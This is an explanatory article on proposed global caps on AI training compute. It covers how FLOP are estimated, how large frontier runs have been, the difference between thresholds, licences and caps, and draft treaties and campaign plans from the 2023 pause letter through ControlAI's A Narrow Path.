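# Global caps on AI training compute

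## What a ceiling on training compute is

A global cap on training compute is a proposed rule that would forbid anyone in the world from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Developers build general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, by running thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit its training data. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Since 2023, campaigners and researchers who fear that people will lose control of a future model have therefore argued for a legal limit on the size of training runs, the same for every company and country. No such limit is in force. Governments already use the size of training runs in law, but only to determine which developers must meet testing, reporting and disclosure requirements.

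### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Writers on AI policy often confuse the total with the speed because "FLOPs" (the plural) and "FLOPS" (per second) look alike. Proposals cite both measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives as typical examples 10^20 FLOP/s for the capacity of a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a single training run. A cluster running at a full 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

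For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, sets out the reasoning. When one token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP per parameter. That makes 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

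training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of the largest models. If a developer runs through the same data twice, the tokens count twice. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, and for those models only the parameters active for each token count.

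A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips achieve. Epoch AI puts this share at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at around 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of peak, 16,000 of them need about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Having both methods helps an inspector, because a developer who understated the number of tokens would still have to account for the chips' running time.

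Outsiders' estimates of training compute are much rougher. Epoch AI says its most confident estimates may be off by a factor of up to 3, and those based on guesses about chips and training time by a factor of up to 31. When a developer has published almost nothing, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. Such errors hardly matter for research on trends, but they would be a serious problem for a court deciding whether a company had exceeded the ceiling. A working ceiling would therefore need the developers' own records.

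A ceiling would also need to define what counts as part of a training run. When Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, it counted only the final training run. If earlier experiments are included, GPT-5 probably used more. The definition would also have to cover later fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for particular skills or behaviour. A rule that left this out would encourage developers to move work from initial training to fine-tuning.

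### How large the biggest runs are

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4.6 × 10^26 two years later. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly thirteen times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so there may have been larger runs since then that are not publicly known. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate largely on public statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague.

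Larger runs have very probably happened since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Chips of that generation peak at around 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If 100,000 of them ran for ninety days at 40 per cent of peak, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The ninety days are an assumption, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

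Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. On paper, it could perform all the arithmetic used to train Llama 3.1 405B in under eighteen hours. Any fixed limit in a treaty will be much smaller relative to the available hardware a few years after the signing.

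### Why regulators look to compute

Regulators care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that directly. Tests of finished models can look for dangerous abilities only after the model exists, and testers find only what they think to look for. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a global "pause button" for large training runs, choose compute as the quantity to limit. Developers must plan and buy compute in advance, and regulators can state it as a number and check it before anyone knows what the model can do.

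The chips are also scarce and come from few places. Nvidia, Google and a handful of other companies design most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Since 2022, 72 per cent of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. A small number of governments and companies could therefore supervise most of the relevant hardware.

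Compute is easier to control than training methods or data because it depends on physical hardware. Anyone can use a training method once it is published, and data is easy to copy, but a supplier can withhold chips. A government can block chip exports or cut off the electricity to a large cluster, which can draw as much power as a city. Most proposals for enforcing a ceiling start with tracking chips.

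However, compute is a poor measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how regulators should set limits, argues that a model's capabilities are already an imperfect guide to the risk it poses, and that compute is an even less direct one. The same 10^26 FLOP could be used to train a chatbot or a model of protein structures. Training methods also improve, so a given number of FLOP produces more capability each year.

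So far, a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP has captured roughly the systems that worried legislators. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for publicly disclosed models above that level, it found 33. Nearly all were general-purpose language models, and a few were video generators. A search of audio, biology and game-playing models found none.

### Threshold, licence and cap

If a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the legal consequences depend on which of three kinds of rule the law contains. People who argue about "compute limits" often have different kinds in mind.

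A developer that crosses a reporting threshold can go ahead with the training run but takes on duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate the model and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total. None of the three laws limits the size of the models a developer can train.

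Lawmakers use a compute threshold as a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says they rely on it mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. More models exceed the thresholds each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. For the higher American threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A legislature that wants to monitor only frontier models has to keep raising the threshold, and the AI Act lets the European Commission do so without a new law.

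Under a licensing system, the developer must apply before it starts a training run, and the regulator may agree, refuse or attach conditions, much as a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine. The FLOP figure determines who has to apply. The regulator uses judgement to decide each application, so two developers planning runs of the same size may get different answers.

Under a hard cap at 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example is not allowed to train the model at all, however careful the company is and whatever its safety case contains. The number of lawful models above the line stays at zero, whereas under a reporting threshold it could climb into the hundreds. (Al Ramiah and colleagues also use "FLOP cap" for a limit built into the chips themselves, which is a way of enforcing such a rule.) Proposals often combine the three, for instance with licences up to some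 size and a prohibition beyond it. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand or more, with some far below the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and some above that used for Grok 4.

The usual defence of compute thresholds does not apply to a cap. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* praises the EU AI Act and a former US executive order for using compute mainly as a filter, and advises against letting it feed directly into high-stakes decisions, as it would under a cap. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being trained, and the world would lose any medicine or science it might have helped produce.

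Supporters of a cap can accept this and still want one. If the worst outcome of a training run is irreversible, and tests cannot reliably reveal it beforehand, then forbidding some harmless runs may be justified. This argument depends on both conditions, so someone who thinks that good tests are achievable, or that the worst outcome is recoverable, has reason to prefer a licence.

### Why the rule would bind everyone

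Stopping large training runs on its own seldom looks attractive to a developer, even one that worries about them, and the table shows why. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to stop at the ceiling or race past it. The numbers rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

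Both developers like joint restraint best and stopping alone least, since the rival would then build the more powerful model anyway and take the customers. A does best to stop if it expects B to stop (4 against 3), and to race if it expects B to race (2 against 1). The same is true for B. Both stopping and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the developers can end up racing, although neither wants that outcome, purely because each doubts the other. A common rule with credible inspection would give them the assurance they lack, and hardly anyone would need to be punished.

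Now let B prefer winning the race to seeing both stop, and leave A as before:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

B now does better by racing whatever A does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if A stops, and 2 instead of 1 if A races. A can see this, so it races too, and both end up with 2, although joint restraint would have given A 4 and B 3. Inspection alone no longer helps, because it would only confirm that B is racing, but a penalty would help. If we treat the ranks as amounts, a penalty of slightly more than 1 on anyone who races makes stopping B's better choice whatever A does. A, who wanted joint restraint all along, then stops too. B even has grounds to vote for the penalty, since it ends up with 3 instead of 2.

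A ceiling is harder to agree on if B is so confident of winning, or so unworried about the danger, that it prefers even an open race to joint restraint. The penalty must then be about twice as large, and B ends up worse off, by its own judgment, than if there were no rule. A developer or government with this preference will not sign voluntarily, so the others would have to persuade it, compensate it or deny it the chips. Much of the disagreement over whether a global ceiling is realistic is about which of these rankings the US and Chinese governments and the leading companies hold.

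A cap is harder to sustain with more developers, because one developer outside it is enough to revive the others' fear of stopping alone. A cap in a single country would make its companies stop while foreign rivals continued, so proponents insist on one limit for the whole world.

The cap is meant to remove only competition over the size of the largest training run, so that no frontier company can pull ahead by outspending the others on it and none has to match a rival that tries. Companies would still compete over training methods, data, price, speed and products, and a developer whose runs never come near the limit would train as before. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 25 had a numerical estimate of training compute. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have ruled out two of those 25, Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

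## 2023: from the pause letter to the first draft treaty

### A request for six months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter said that the pause should include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue.

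The letter contains no FLOP figure. It called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but a developer cannot measure a system's power before training it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, though Epoch AI's later estimate would put an equivalent ceiling at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The institute also mentioned limits on compute, an idea it took from OpenAI. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute used for new models, and the institute replied that this point had come.

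*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported more than 1,000 signatories to the pause letter on 29 March. They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, the researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, and Elon Musk, who had funded and advised the Future of Life Institute. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The 2026 count is 31,810, so nearly nine in ten signatures came in the first six weeks.

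No leading company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the company may have had little to stop during those months. In July Musk announced xAI, which later trained Grok-3.

In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) welcomed the company leaders' concern mainly as grounds for regulation. It called for licences, audits before large training runs, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

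### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month moratorium, though better than none, was far from enough. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and he gave his reasons in TIME on 29 March. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its state in 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He also thought researchers would have to get it right the first time, because a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it.

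He proposed that governments shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower that cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. The rule would apply worldwide and indefinitely, including to governments and armed forces. He gave no figure for the cap. He considered an exception for systems trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, but would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters.

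Yudkowsky was also unusually open about enforcement. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, the members should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. After readers accused him of calling for nuclear strikes, he clarified that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that people who propose one should admit the harm this can cause, and that states should announce in advance what they would fight over. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten a non-member in this way.

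*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* came up at a White House press briefing, as a reader noted in a comment on a forum copy of the article. Another reader was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit to strikes even against nuclear powers.

The threat is an extreme form of the penalty needed to deter a government that prefers racing to joint restraint. It also means that a coalition could start without universal agreement, which Yudkowsky considered impossible to reach. However, the coalition would accept a higher risk of nuclear war in exchange for a lower risk from AI. That exchange is clearly worthwhile to someone who shares his near-certainty of extinction, but it could well be a bad one for someone who puts the danger from one illegal training run at one in a thousand. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

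### PauseAI and its changing line

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. That month five members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one with a placard that called a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable, as Volpicelli (2023) reported in *Rag-tag group*. The group's main goal, by its own account in PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, was to get one government to organise an international summit. The British government announced one within weeks of the first protest. PauseAI points to the timing, but there were weightier influences. In an article that year, Barten and Meindertsma noted that the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister had both echoed the warnings about extinction. (Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory,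 a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks.)

PauseAI wants a global pause because it expects competition to keep any company or country from stopping alone, according to its *Theory of Change*. The group still urges individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

PauseAI has changed the wording of its demand. On 9 October 2024, it was asking for a halt to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (PauseAI, 2024). This covered any system that had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. By 4 February 2025, it was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). Several companies had overtaken GPT-4 by then, so the old wording was out of date.

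PauseAI barely changed the threshold. It kept the limits on parameters and FLOP, but instead of comparing models with GPT-4, it used an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent on it.

These tests can give different answers for the same model. GPT-4 is over the FLOP limit by a factor of two, although the 2024 slogan would have allowed another model like it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is well under the FLOP limit. Its developer reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its 671 billion total parameters are also below the parameter limit. Only its reported MMLU score of 88.5 per cent would have put it in the forbidden group, and developers can only predict that score before they train a model.

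PauseAI's proposed pause is closer to a licensing system that refuses approval until a developer can guarantee safety. An international agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size. The group suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters, which is smaller than some models from 2019. If nobody ever learns to make the most powerful general systems safe, the agency would never approve them. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers the objection that safety researchers need new models to study by saying that the agency could let selected runs go ahead.

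PauseAI's plan for reaching a treaty changed more than its technical threshold did. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. In 2025, because three summits had produced nothing legally binding, it asked for a new, faster process that would involve both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added a provision that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system even after it had been found safe, for example because they objected to the values its builders had given it.

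All these versions contain a long-term section that goes well beyond a compute ceiling. PauseAI expects training to become so cheap that someone could build a dangerous system on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, limiting progress in chips. This would be far more intrusive than a compute ceiling, because governments would control scientific papers and chip design as well as a few dozen data centres.

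### Why some campaigners wanted a treaty

Meanwhile, the companies had begun to offer their own rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew and to add matching safeguards. A month later *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) rejected that approach and proposed a global compute cap instead. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil both worked for ControlAI, a campaign group, and Miotti also worked for the AI company Conjecture. The version now online lists only Miotti (2023) as its author.

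Their main complaint was about the burden of proof. Under a scaling policy, a company may continue until testers find a dangerous ability, whereas the builder of a nuclear plant must show beforehand that the plant is safe. They also pointed out that a company could set its policy aside if it judged a competitor reckless. Nobody, including Anthropic, yet knew what safeguards a human-level system would need, so testers might find a danger too late to help.

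Other proposals appeared in time for the British summit that November. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published an essay calling for firm limits on compute. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* called for limits on the compute used to train any model, to be lowered as algorithms improved, along with a joint safety laboratory, shared access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter used the word "thresholds", and one reader asked whether this meant a maximum. The summary in Content Engine's press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, refers explicitly to limits. However, Bengio, who signed the letter, said in the same release that companies building systems above a certain level should have to show that those systems are safe. This is an argument for licensing, which a person can support without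 wanting a cap.

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a treaty blueprint, also dates from 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists it with Miotti's papers and PauseAI's plan. Miotti cites it as related to his own draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which came out in November 2023.

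### The draft, article by article

Article I of Miotti's draft, which defines the terms, counts only operations on 32-bit numbers as FLOP. To save time, developers do most of the multiplication in training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that much of its training run did not count.

Article II requires every member state to prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Training GPT-4 had taken about twenty times that much compute. The ban covers development, deployment, possession and use, and the draft has no exemption for existing models. Read literally, it would have forced OpenAI to withdraw and delete GPT-4.

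Developers could still train models using between 10^21 FLOP (the "Danger Threshold") and the ceiling if they followed safeguards such as security rules, outside audits and estimates of the probability of an accident. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, so regulation would begin with projects that a small university group can afford. States would also have to ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute went into them.

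Miotti's reasons for choosing 10^24 support a low ceiling, but they don't favor that number over 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. Miotti describes it as roughly the size of ChatGPT, and argues that AI systems at the time already did well on demanding exams, that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and that most AI projects need far less compute. The paper also mistakenly warns that setting the ceiling too *low* could let someone build human-level AI outside the rules, which is the risk of setting it too high.

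Under Article III, the members would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the ceiling. According to the draft, compute is an imperfect measure, and dangerous systems will need less of it over time. However, the draft contains no formula for lowering the ceiling and no voting rule. If the members could not agree, the ceiling would stay where it was while training methods improved. Article VI would give a future agency the power to adjust the thresholds, without specifying how that power relates to the annual meetings.

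Article IV requires each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the ceiling, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model already in use. In the policy paper, Miotti suggests a drill in which a government and OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Inspectors would have to work quickly, because a cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 43 hours. An authority that read weekly reports could learn of a violation after the run had finished.

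Article V deals with monitoring. States must report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips and how many, and they must allow checks that would reveal secret sites as well as misuse of declared ones. The draft does not define a large concentration, leaves access for independent inspectors to later negotiations, and states no penalty for a country that breaks the rules. A nervous government would want these points settled before it restricted its own companies.

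Under Article VI, members likewise agree only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, which would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful AI, and adjust the thresholds. It could lift the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that people could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Article VII adds a promise to share the benefits of safe AI around the world.

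Article VIII sets up a hotline between national leaders and requires civilian developers to report dangerous capabilities and suspected violations. States must protect whistleblowers, defined in the draft as people who report unlawful or dangerous development to their own government or to a trusted international agency, so an engineer who went to a newspaper would not qualify. Reporting to an international agency matters most when the government itself is running the illegal project, but until the agency exists, an engineer in that position would have no obvious body to contact.

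The remaining articles cover the arms race, review meetings, stricter national laws, disputes, membership and official languages. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two countries ratify it. Any two would be enough, whether the United States and China or two countries with no large data centres.

### What Miotti took from arms control

Miotti's draft treaty borrows heavily from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The preamble adapts the NPT's language about averting a catastrophe for all humankind, and Article IX turns the NPT's promise to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race into a promise about AI. As in the NPT, a country may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but Miotti lengthened the notice period from three months to six. North Korea invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause in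 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A country leaving an AI treaty could move much faster, because it would already have the chips and could pass 10^24 FLOP within days of the notice period ending.

Unlike the NPT, the draft treats all members alike. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others give them up in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and many of the others have resented that division ever since. Miotti's draft bans the same systems for everyone, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits a whole class of weapons for all its members. Miotti closely follows that convention's wording on disputes. But the convention also includes an inspection organisation and detailed inspection rules, and Miotti postponed both. This makes the draft shorter and easier to sign but leaves out much of what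 would make other countries trust it.

With TAISC and the open letter the draft shares a limit on training compute combined with an international institution.

Miotti hoped that one major country would impose a national cap immediately, that governments would see the treaty at a second summit six months after the first, and that most major AI powers would sign it within a year. None of this happened. The governments at the British summit agreed on a declaration that acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limit on training.

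### One builder above the ceiling

The draft treaty allows nobody to train above the ceiling, but *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a policy paper from earlier in October (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), makes an exception for the consortium it proposes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above 10^24 FLOP, keep a register of advanced chips, and deny those chips to countries that stayed out. Only the consortium could train larger models, on computers cut off from the internet, with strict vetting of staff and prison for anyone who leaked its secrets. The paper suggests basing it in a neutral location such as Singapore.

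The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build versions that are provably safe. It would move on to more capable models only after succeeding, and would stop if it could not prove safety. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, for instance in medicine, and all members would share the results.

Exempting the consortium is hard to reconcile with the reason for having a ceiling. Supporters want the ceiling because nobody in any country knows how to control a sufficiently powerful AI. Good locks and background checks keep thieves out, but they do not make a system safe for the people who run it. If models just above the ceiling are harmless, governments will ask why their own hospitals and armies may not build them. If those models may be lethal, the consortium should not build them either. A ban that applies to everyone is also much easier to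 explain to voters and rivals than one that exempts a chosen group. Yudkowsky ruled out exceptions partly because China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

The main argument for MAGIC is that a company that spends an extra year on safety may lose to one that does not, while a laboratory without rivals can take that year. MAGIC could also study dangerous behaviour that smaller models do not show. Countries with no frontier companies would have a reason to join, because they would gain a share in the technology and some say over it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one laboratory may produce fewer ideas than many competing groups. They also concede that if MAGIC invented a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, it could make everyone else's largest models more dangerous. They leave aside whether governments would agree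 to the plan.

The exemption makes sense if haste is the main danger, but much less if nobody knows how to control the result. The promise to stop unless there is proof of safety reduces this problem, but Miotti and his colleagues admit that experts did not know how to produce such proof. Article VI of the draft treaty handles this better because it keeps the ceiling in place for everyone until the evidence exists. However, some of that evidence may require experiments on models above the ceiling. If so, the members would eventually have to approve particular experiments, as PauseAI proposes, and they could do that one run at a time without giving any laboratory a standing right to build such models.

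## 2024 to early 2025: A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

The draft treaties of 2023 postponed the questions governments would argue about most, such as who inspects, who decides and what a company may still build. Two longer plans proposed answers. In October 2024 ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, published *A Narrow Path*, which starts with national licences and ends with international institutions. In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, expanded his 2023 essay into *Keep the Future Human*, a much longer case for two fixed limits on compute, one for training a model and one for running it.

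### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI assumed that AI could cause human extinction and asked what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. It wanted countries to agree on that response because it saw dangers in one power imposing it on the rest.

A Narrow Path proposes three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions meant to keep those laws from collapsing if governments come into conflict or a state or private group develops AI in secret. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually build far more powerful systems and keep control of them.

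The 20 years are how long the protection should last, not an estimate of how long the research will take. Yudkowsky had guessed that making a superhuman system safe could easily take 30 years. If he was right, governments would have to renew the ban before the research was finished.

Phase 0 includes a treaty, but most of the mechanisms for holding countries to it come in Phase 1. A country that moves first therefore risks stopping alone, at least for a while.

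### Four prohibitions at any size

ControlAI also condensed the national part of the plan into short briefs for lawmakers. The general version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists four kinds of AI that nobody may build, however little compute the training takes:

- systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks
- systems without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous abilities
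- systems that can escape their environment or reach outside networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers that degree of access unsafe by design
- systems that improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that humans did not write directly

The third prohibition gives regulators a lot of discretion. Many useful products need access to outside networks, so officials would have to decide how much access is too much, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same product depending on how cautious they are.

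Early readers objected most to the fourth rule. One thought it would prevent few additional disasters and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. A member of the team behind the plan answered that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation, and leaves ordinary handwritten software alone. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, as is nearly every useful AI product today. The definition protects ordinary programmers but not the AI companies, which are the ones that would fight the rule.

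ControlAI wrote a separate version of the brief for the United States, and its clause on safety cases contains a drafting error. The clause forbids developing or deploying AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which would permit only systems for which no such case can be made. The general version states the condition correctly.

### Three licences and a regulator

In addition to its prohibitions, A Narrow Path proposes a licensing system with two numerical thresholds. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, about half the compute used for GPT-4. The applicant would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down if the risks became unacceptable.

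Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The threshold is so low that a single site of that size could not train a model requiring a training licence in any useful time. A hundred H100s reach 10^17 FLOP/s at peak speed, and at 40 per cent of peak they would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. A low threshold makes it harder to spread one large run over many small sites, but regulators would have to deal with many universities and ordinary businesses.

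The third licence covers applications built on a licensed model. The developer declares what the product is for, and approval is automatic if the product adds no significant capability. ControlAI explains in the American version that this would stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval only for one narrow use of it.

A regulator that finds a violation can revoke the licences, delete the AI system and pursue the developer in criminal court. Under the full plan, regulators could also shut down entire projects, have teams dismissed and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

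For the United States, ControlAI proposes turning the AI Safety Institute, which the government created in November 2023, into an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from AI companies could fund it, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. The brief justifies these proposals on grounds of American national security and has no section on a treaty. That may win support in Washington, though a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the aim was shared restraint or American control.

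These rules require a developer to ask permission for a training run of 10^25 FLOP or more. The briefs don't forbid a run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP if the regulator approves it, so the national part of the plan is a licence in the sense explained earlier, combined with absolute bans on certain abilities. ControlAI has since put more emphasis on the bans. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, rejects a halt to new American data centres in favour of prohibiting superintelligence itself.

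A ban on abilities addresses people's fears more directly than a cap on training compute, but it is harder to enforce in time, because a regulator might discover a breach only after the forbidden system existed. Until the measuring methods of Phase 2 are available, officials would have to prevent such breaches by refusing training licences.

### The international bodies

Phase 1 would create an International AI Safety Commission to set and oversee common rules, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Member countries would pool researchers and money in GUARD, which would work on making powerful AI safe and share the benefits among them.

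GUARD resembles the Multinational AGI Consortium that Miotti and his colleagues had proposed a year earlier and, like the consortium, seems to be allowed to train models that nobody else may. One early reader described the core of the plan as a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors, and another suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions so that the industry would accept it. If GUARD does have this privilege, the objection to the consortium's exemption applies to it too.

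GUARD also serves as an inducement. A country that gives up its own frontier projects gets a place in the joint one, which may matter more than any promise about safety to a government that fears falling behind.

### Would it work in China?

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited outsiders to look for flaws in the plan. *Local detours on a narrow path* (2025), which came out of that event, considers how the treaty would fare in China's political system.

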